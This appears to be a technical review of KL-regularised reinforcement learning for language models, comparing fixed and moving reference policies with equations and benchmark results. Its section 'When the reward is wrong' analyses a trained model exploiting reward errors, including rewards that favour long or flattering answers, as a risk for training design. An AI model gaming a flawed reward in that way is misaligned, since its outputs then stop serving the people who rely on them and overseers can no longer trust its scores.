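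Cohen and colleagues estimate V(x) before training by drawing 800 responses per prompt from the reference model. For a problem the reference model solves 1% of the time, their formula gives V(x) = −0.4. A correct program has a reward of 0, so its log ratios must add up to 0.4/β, or 4.6. This makes it about 100 times more likely than before. A failed program has to become about 1,000 times less likely.

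One method defines each token's advantage as β ln(π/π_ref), and the value of a partial response as the prompt's value V(x) plus the sum of the advantages of its tokens so far. These values satisfy the soft Bellman equation at every intermediate token, whatever the network's weights. Soft Q-learning has to learn this consistency step by step, but here only the value of the complete response can be wrong, and training moves it towards the reward.

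Cohen and colleagues used Soft Policy Optimization to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on programming contests for 100,000 steps, and compared it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method, at the same β. Pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts is correct, rose steadily with Soft Policy Optimization but declined somewhat with PPO. Replacing half of the new samples with stored solutions, some written by people, raised pass@10 further.

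PPO solved 8.4% of problems on a single attempt, against 6.3% for the version with stored solutions and 6.0% for the version without them. It had quickly learned to repeat one solution per problem, which helps the first attempt but adds little on the next nine. Both methods have the same optimum in theory, so the difference must come from how they train and the data they use. A KL penalty in the objective therefore doesn't guarantee that the trained policy will be as varied as the optimal one.

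Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, take V(x) from the model's own logits at the start of the response, as β v(x), so they don't have to estimate it. They prove that the method approaches the optimal regularised policy even with data from other policies, if that data covers the relevant states well enough. They trained two Qwen models on about 17,400 mathematics problems and tested them on six benchmarks. With four responses per prompt, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 45.4% when trained with their method and 44.1% with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. With one response per prompt, their method averaged 42.9% and PPO 41.9%, and their method used a third less memory than PPO.

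These are small leads. The method also lacks ShiQ's correction for the initial logits, but this omission seems to have done little harm, possibly because β is only 0.002. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, R/β is 500, which is probably much larger than any error in the level of the logits.

Yuan and colleagues also report a benefit from minimising the whole error directly instead of repeating Q-learning updates. M-VI uses repeated updates, so the two-anchor target would have to overcome this disadvantage before its averaging could help.

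Li (2026), in *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning*, subtracts from each response's error the average error of the other responses to the same prompt. These responses share V(x), so it cancels, and the level of the logits no longer matters in that part of the loss. A smaller part of the loss keeps the original error. On Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, this raised the success rate over 16 attempts from 74% to 84%. The success rate on a single attempt rose only from 55% to 56%, but it reached 64% when Li also relabelled failed attempts as correct solutions for the number they had reached.

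| Method | Value of the prompt |
|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Estimated from 800 reference samples, then fixed |
| Clavier and colleagues, sequence-level version | β(v(x) − v_ref(x)), from both models' logits |
| Yuan and colleagues | βv(x), from the trained model's logits |
| Li | Mostly cancelled by comparing responses to the same prompt |

All four avoid the separate value network, or critic, that PPO normally trains. *TPPO* (2026) reports that such critics fail to track how the value changes from one token to the next. This strengthens the case for deriving values from the policy, although the paper's own approach is to improve the critic.

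### Progress advantage

The equation also works in reverse. If training has already produced π∗, comparing it with π_ref reveals how good each action was. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, call the result the progress advantage:

A∗(s,a) = q∗(s,a) − V∗(s) = β ln( π∗(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) )

In M-VI, τ ln π is likewise an action's value minus a smoothed maximum. The formula holds even when a tool or a user replies unpredictably, because q∗ averages over the possible replies. Recovering the reward is harder in that case, because it also requires the values of the current and next states, which the two policies alone don't determine.

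Because V∗ is a log-sum-exp, the average of A∗ under π∗ is β KL(π∗||π_ref), which is positive unless the two policies agree. Oh and colleagues are therefore not quite right to describe the advantage as a comparison with the average action. The positive average also means that a sum over tokens will tend to favour longer responses. Averaging over tokens, one of the options they tested, removes this effect.

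They used the score to choose the best of eight attempts on four benchmarks for agents that use tools. The chosen attempts succeeded 38.8% of the time for a small Gemma model and 62.1% for a Qwen model, compared with 33.1% and 54.7% for an average attempt. The other scoring methods they tested, including reward models trained for the purpose, reached at most 33.6% and 55.8%. The gains came mainly from the online shopping and airline customer service benchmarks. On the other two, always taking the most likely token did at least as well as choosing among eight attempts.

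The score also helped predict whether an attempt had succeeded. On airline tasks, it ranked a random success above a random failure 72% to 87% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. On retail tasks the range was 66% to 72%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as a judge, did much better for three of the four models. Oh and colleagues chose the best way of combining token scores for each task, which inflates the main results, but they report that a single rule still beat the baselines.

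The theory assumes that the trained model is optimal and that π_ref is the model from which its training started. Companies rarely release that starting model, so Oh and colleagues usually substituted a public base model. To measure the effect of this substitution, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model themselves on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. When they used the true reference, choosing among 128 attempts by score yielded a successful one on all 64 puzzles. With the base model as the reference, the same method beat random choice by only 4.1 percentage points.

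They also argue that the formula covers training without an explicit KL penalty, because clipping in methods such as PPO limits how far probabilities can change. But their proof requires the trained policy to stay close to π_ref, and PPO's clip compares each new policy with the one that generated the latest data, so many small steps can take the model far from where it began. If updates are exact and the previous policy is the only anchor, ln(π/π_ref) is a scaled sum of all past value estimates, plus a term that is the same for every action. This sum isn't the optimal advantage, but it may still rank actions well, which could explain why the score works for these models.

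## Language models: staying close to the previous policy

No published work appears to have trained a language model with the Munchausen term; literature searches under several wordings in December 2026 found none. The nearest targets, such as the one in ShiQ by Clavier and colleagues, use the logarithm of a fixed reference model where Vieillard and colleagues use the logarithm of the current policy. However, several methods keep a language model close to its own recent versions, and one of them, used for two well-known models, has almost the same target as M-VI with α = 1.

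### KLQ: a partial step as a penalty

Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, present a method called KLQ that learns action values for tokens. It expresses each value through the policy:

Q(s,a) = τ ln( π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ) + V(s)

The language model supplies π, and an extra output on the same network supplies V(s). Training Q therefore changes the policy directly. The policy starts as the fine-tuned model, and V(s) is initialised randomly.

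To pass the final reward back to early tokens quickly, KLQ uses λ-returns, which blend one-step targets with sums over many steps. Write BQ_k for the expected value of this target. KLQ can move the whole way to it or only a fraction η of the way:

Q_{k+1} = (1−η) Q_k + η BQ_k

Brown and colleagues call this fraction α, which here denotes the Munchausen coefficient. The policy is proportional to π_ref exp(Q/τ), so averaging two sets of values multiplies powers of the corresponding policies:

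π_{k+1} ∝ π_k^(1−η) π_ref^η exp(η BQ_k/τ)

By the general formula for an anchor, this is the policy that maximises

Σ_a π BQ_k − τ KL(π||π_ref) − τ((1−η)/η) KL(π||π_k)

Taking a partial step on the action values is therefore equivalent to penalising KL divergence from the previous policy. At τ = 0.05, the penalty has a weight of 0.45 for a step of η = 0.1 and zero for a full step.

The exponent on the previous policy is 1−η in KLQ and α in M-VI, so η corresponds to 1−α. This match is exact for the greedy step, but the two methods differ elsewhere. KLQ stores an average of past estimates, while M-VI stores a sum, so KLQ doesn't widen the action gap. KLQ's target also penalises later tokens only for their distance from π_ref, not from the previous policy.

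Brown and colleagues compared KLQ with PPO on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and writing the last reply in a conversation. Both methods started from fine-tuned versions of Pythia-1B and trained on 75,000 responses scored by a reward model. The methods reached similar rewards in almost the same time, although KLQ sometimes lagged on the conversation task. Varying τ gave similar trade-offs for both between reward and distance from π_ref. The settings came from a PPO implementation, which may have put KLQ at a disadvantage.

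In a separate comparison, GPT-4o mini judged pairs of responses to 32 prompts per task, with each pair shown in both orders, and KLQ had the higher win rate at every τ tested. But with 32 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and the second ordering adds little independent evidence. The published intervals are 80% intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95% intervals.

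Every run used η = 1, so none of them tested the penalty towards the previous policy. The network took only four gradient steps on each batch of 192 responses, so it probably moved only part of the way to its target. The theorem assumes that each regression runs to its minimum, so it doesn't give the weight of any penalty caused by this partial move.

### Policy mirror descent in the Kimi models

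Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 (2025) and Kimi K2 used the previous policy as their anchor in practice. At each round, the current model π_t generates responses and becomes the reference. The ideal next model maximises expected reward minus τ KL(π||π_t), which gives

π_{t+1}(y|x) = π_t(y|x) exp(R(x,y)/τ) / Z_t(x)

This is policy mirror descent with a whole response as a single action. The Kimi method fits the new model by regression, and replaces τ ln Z_t(x), which is hard to estimate, with R̄(x), the mean reward of the sampled responses to the prompt. Multiplied through by τ, its loss is the average of

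( τ ln π(y|x) − [ R(x,y) + τ ln π_t(y|x) − R̄(x) ] )²

The square bracket contains the reward plus τ times the logarithm of the current policy. Apart from the baseline R̄, this is the M-VI target with α = 1 for a one-step problem. Nothing follows a complete response, so there is no next-state value to bootstrap from. The Kimi models therefore come very close to using the Munchausen term, though only for whole responses, not individual tokens.

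Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, worked out what the mean baseline does. The fitted policy solves a different problem, with an additional penalty:

E[R] − τ KL(π||π_t) − (λ/2τ) χ²(π||π_t)

The χ² divergence is the average under π_t of (π/π_t − 1)², so it penalises large increases in probability especially heavily. λ is set by the requirement that probabilities sum to 1. For rewards of 0 and 1 and a small τ, λ is about τp(1−p), where p is the current success rate. The weight on χ² is then about p(1−p)/2, which doesn't vanish as τ falls.

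This makes the update much smaller when success is rare. With τ = 0.05, if a model answers correctly 10% of the time, an exact mirror descent step would raise its success rate to almost 100%, while minimising the regression loss with the mean baseline would raise it to about 90%. From a success rate of 1%, the exact step again reaches almost 100%, but the regression solution reaches only about 38%.

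Caution is useful because both baselines come from a few samples. Suppose the baseline for a wrong response comes from the other 15 responses in its group. If all 15 are wrong, both methods leave the wrong response's log-probability unchanged. If just one happens to be correct, the exact formula lowers the wrong response's target by 17.3, while the mean baseline lowers it by 1.3. In the experiments, the version that estimated Z_t was highly unstable and could collapse even with a much larger τ.

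Xu and colleagues trained two Qwen models on about 17,000 mathematics problems, sampling responses to 512 prompts at a time and taking 16 gradient steps on each batch. They tested the models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and averaged accuracy over 32 attempts at each problem. The table includes GSPO, a variant of GRPO that weights whole responses instead of individual tokens.

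| Method | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Qwen3, 30 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13.8% | 32.2% |
| GSPO | 13.8% | 44.0% |
| Policy gradient with fresh samples at each step | 18.5% | not reported |
| Mirror descent with mean baseline | 17.6–19.6% | 42.6–44.0% |

The ranges cover different values of τ. On the smaller model, the middle value scored two points below the values on either side, so differences of that size may be noise. Mirror descent clearly beat GRPO on both models but only matched GSPO on the larger one. It ran 4.6 times as fast as the policy gradient that needed fresh samples at each step, because it could generate responses in large batches.

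These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the choice of anchor, because GRPO's clipping also limits movement away from the policy that generated the data, and no run used the same regression loss with a fixed reference policy.

### Five rounds with a fixed and a moving reference

The earlier two-action example comparing a fixed and a moving reference also applies to a prompt with two completions. The first has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 0.1, and the second has a reward of 0 and a starting probability of 0.9. With a penalty weight of 1 and exact rounds, the probabilities are the same as before. The two added divergence columns show how far the policy with the moving reference moves.

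| Round | Fixed reference | Moving reference | KL from the previous round | KL from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 1.58 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 1.96 |

Each round moves the policy by at most 0.12, but after five rounds the policy is 1.96 from where it began. A small KL divergence between successive models therefore does not show that the latest one is still close to the original.

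After t exact rounds at weight τ, the policy is proportional to π_ref exp(tR/τ). A single round with a fixed reference and a weight of τ/t would give the same policy, so five rounds at weight 1 are equivalent to one round at weight 0.2. This raises the question of why one would move the reference instead of choosing a smaller penalty.

### Why the path can matter

Gradient methods may take far too long to reach the optimum of a weakly regularised problem. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, analyse how this happens. They measure a model's coverage by the average number of samples needed to find a best response. A model can lose coverage even while its expected reward rises.

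Suppose a model can give three responses with rewards 1, 0.95 and 0 and probabilities 10%, 80% and 10%, so the expected reward is 0.86. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, changes each response's logit in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and the expected reward, which gives 0.014, 0.072 and −0.086. The second response's logit rises about five times as much as the best one's because the model already produces the second response so often. With a learning rate of 0.2, the probability of the best response falls to 9.9%. An exact mirror descent step with weight 1 instead multiplies each probability by exp(R) and renormalises, which raises the probability of the best response to 11.1%.

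Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which this effect is extreme. The starting model gives the best response at least a sixth of the time, but exact policy gradients drive that probability almost to zero before training recovers. The number of steps needed to come within ε of the maximum reward grows exponentially in 1/√ε. A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't help, because a penalty weak enough to allow a near-optimal policy does little to stop the probability of the best response from collapsing.

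Resetting the reference allows a stronger penalty. Each round has an easy target close to the current model, and the rounds add up. If every round is accurate enough, the final policy loses at most

τ ln(2C)/T

after T rounds, where C is the starting model's coverage. For a model that finds a best response 1% of the time on every prompt, C is 100. With τ = 1, it would take 530 rounds to bring this bound down to 0.01.

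The accuracy condition is strict, requiring each round's policy in that example to be within a KL divergence of about 8 × 10⁻¹¹ of its target. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and practical runs take far fewer steps than they would need to meet it. The KL penalty has zero gradient at its anchor, so the first gradient step after a reset is identical to a REINFORCE step. The penalty offers protection only in the later steps of each round, so frequent resets with little training between them may lose the benefit.

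Huang and colleagues prove full convergence guarantees for simplified versions of PPO and the Kimi method, assuming that the policy's logits and the reward are linear in the same fixed features. For PPO with resets but no clipping, the bound on the number of gradient steps grows as 1/ε³, up to logarithmic factors. The Kimi version needs a stronger penalty to control the error from its mean baseline, and its bound grows as 1/ε^3.5. The analysis does not cover Soft Policy Optimization, by Cohen and colleagues, because that method keeps a fixed reference policy.

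### Resets and moving averages in practice

The simplest way to move the anchor is to reset it periodically. The trainer penalises distance from π_ref for a while, then replaces π_ref with the current model. Huang and colleagues list DeepSeek's training procedures and ProRL, a 2025 method, as examples. ProRL reported that a penalty for distance from a fixed reference could come to dominate the loss and slow learning, and introduced resets to counteract this.

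Huang and colleagues measured the benefit on a small constructed problem. With a reset every 100 gradient steps, training improved quickly, while REINFORCE with a fixed reference stayed on a plateau for a long time. Both methods used exact gradients, so the difference comes from optimisation rather than sampling noise. The experiment doesn't show how large the benefit would be in a language model.

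Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, move the anchor a little after every gradient step instead. Its weights θ_ref follow an exponential moving average of the model's weights θ:

θ_ref ← ρ θ_ref + (1−ρ) θ

With ρ = 1 the anchor never moves, and with ρ = 0 it is a copy of the latest model. M-VI averages log-probabilities instead of weights, but the two kinds of averaging should behave similarly for small changes.

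Zhang and Ba also calculate how far the model runs ahead of its anchor. Let κ be the learning rate times the penalty weight times the curvature of the KL divergence in some direction of weight space. If the reward gradient stays constant, the penalty reduces the model's speed in that direction to a fraction

(1−ρ) / (1−ρ+κ)

of its unpenalised speed. At ρ = 0.9 and κ = 0.1, for example, the model moves at half speed. As ρ approaches 1 the speed falls to zero, which is the fixed-reference case. The penalty can also be too strong for the learning rate. The gap between model and anchor oscillates when κ exceeds ρ and becomes unstable when κ exceeds 1+ρ.

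Their agent applies the penalty separately to each token, so a token is penalised for its own divergence from the anchor but not for any divergence it makes likely later in the response. In M-VI's terms, the penalty is in the greedy step but not the evaluation step, like the previous-policy penalty in KLQ. Davey and colleagues proved for their own setting that errors still average in this case. Zhang and Ba argue that the token-level penalty works better for long reasoning because the sequence-level version penalises each early token for all the divergence that follows it.

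Combined with GRPO, the method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of hard mathematics problems, from 50.8% to 53.9%. A 3-billion-parameter model that answered questions using a search engine improved more, from 29.7% to 45.8% on HotpotQA and from 27.4% to 40.5% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The method uses both the moving anchor and a better estimate of the KL divergence, which is exact for the most likely tokens and uses sampling for the rest, so these figures don't show how much the anchor contributed. On mathematics, the method also raised the chance that at least one of several attempts would succeed, so the higher accuracy didn't come only from repeating one kind of answer.

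A moving average of gradients works differently. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (Wang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) uses one with a fixed reference, so the averaging changes how training reaches the optimum but not the optimum itself.

### When the reward is wrong

If the rewarded completion in the two-completion example exploits a mistake in the reward, the fixed reference is safer because it limits that completion's probability to 0.23. With the moving reference, the probability reaches 0.94 after five rounds and approaches 1 with further rounds.

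The contrast is greater for rare behaviour. Suppose a completion has a starting probability of one in a million and the reward wrongly favours it by 1 over everything else. At a penalty weight of 1, its probability stays below three in a million with a fixed reference but passes one half by the fourteenth round with a moving one. In a real run the model might never sample such a completion, and the reward error would then do no harm. If the model does sample it, the moving reference puts no lasting limit on its probability.

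Brown and colleagues give the usual reason for a fixed penalty, which is to keep responses plausible and prevent the language model from over-optimising an imperfect reward model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* makes the related argument that the standard reinforcement learning objective causes a language model's distribution to collapse. This argument also applies to a moving anchor if training runs long enough, because the penalty vanishes as the policy settles, leaving only the reward.

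The argument reverses when the reward is correct. If the one-in-a-million completion is the only right answer, the fixed reference suppresses the answer that training should find. Huang and colleagues' guarantees apply to this setting. They hold for whatever reward the trainer supplies, so they don't establish that the reward is correct. The experiments by Xu and colleagues likewise rewarded correct final answers, and Zhang and Ba describe the rewards in their settings as reliable. Their good results are evidence for moving anchors where answers are easy to check, but not where a learned model supplies the score.

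Brown and colleagues did use learned reward models. KLQ and PPO received similar scores from these models, but the separate judge preferred KLQ's responses, so the scores evidently didn't reflect everything the judge valued. Because η was 1 throughout, the experiment can't show whether a penalty for moving away from the previous policy would have widened or narrowed this discrepancy.

The kind of error also matters. If a reward model makes independent errors at every round, a moving anchor averages them, just as M-VI averages errors in its value estimates. But a systematic preference for long or flattering answers builds up at the same rate as a real improvement. The χ² penalty in the Kimi method slows this buildup but doesn't stop it. Xu and colleagues note that a similar mixed penalty has guarantees against over-optimisation in preference training, but those guarantees don't automatically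 carry over when the anchor moves at every round.

One way to limit the total change in the policy is to stop early, since a few rounds are equivalent to a moderate fixed penalty when each round is exact. Another is to penalise divergence from both the previous policy and a fixed reference, as *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) does in its mirror descent update. The first penalty limits each step, and the second limits the total change.

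### Rewarding a model's own confidence

The Munchausen term rewards actions that are already likely under the policy, so it resembles training that rewards a language model for producing text to which it assigns high probability. The two differ in how the rest of the update uses the log-probability.

Suppose that the reward is c ln π_k, with no reward from the task, and the update also has an entropy bonus of weight τ. For a single choice, the next policy is then

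π_{k+1} ∝ π_k^(c/τ)

In M-VI, c is ατ, so the exponent is α, which never exceeds 1, and the term alone never sharpens a policy. With α = 0.9, for example, a policy that chooses between two responses with probabilities of 60% and 40% moves to 59% and 41%. If c were 2τ, the probability of the first response would rise to 69% after one update and 84% after two. With no entropy bonus, it would rise to 100% in one update.

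In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) tested that last case by rewarding each response with its log-probability under a fixed base model. They used no KL penalty or entropy bonus, so the best policy always gives the base model's single most likely response. They compared this with a reward for correct answers, using the same training procedure. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, for a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters.

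| Reward | Early-stopped checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the base model | 63.5% | 19.6% |
| Same, with the end-of-text token left out | 63.1% | 60.0% |
| Correct answer | 66.8% | 66.9% |

Confidence training did nearly as well as training on correct answers if stopped early enough, but collapsed if it continued. Mittal and colleagues trace the collapse to response length. Every token adds a negative number to the log-probability, so short responses tend to score higher. At an average probability of 0.9 per token, a 20-token answer has a log-probability of −2.1, while a 200-token solution has −21. Excluding the end-of-response token from the reward prevented most of the collapse.

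M-VI does not favour short responses in this way once learning settles. The Munchausen term then almost cancels the entropy term from the same policy, leaving an entropy bonus of weight (1−α)τ. This bonus is never negative, so with little discounting it would, if anything, favour longer responses.

Sharpening can also work without training. Power sampling, a 2025 method by Karan and Du, draws whole responses from a more concentrated version of the base model's distribution. In Mittal and colleagues' tests, it improved on the base models for the easier problems. On recent competition problems, it did worse than ordinary sampling from a stronger 4-billion-parameter model, and training on correct answers gave the best results. When Mittal and colleagues combined a sharpened reference model with a reward for correct answers, giving the reward more weight made training more accurate and more stable.
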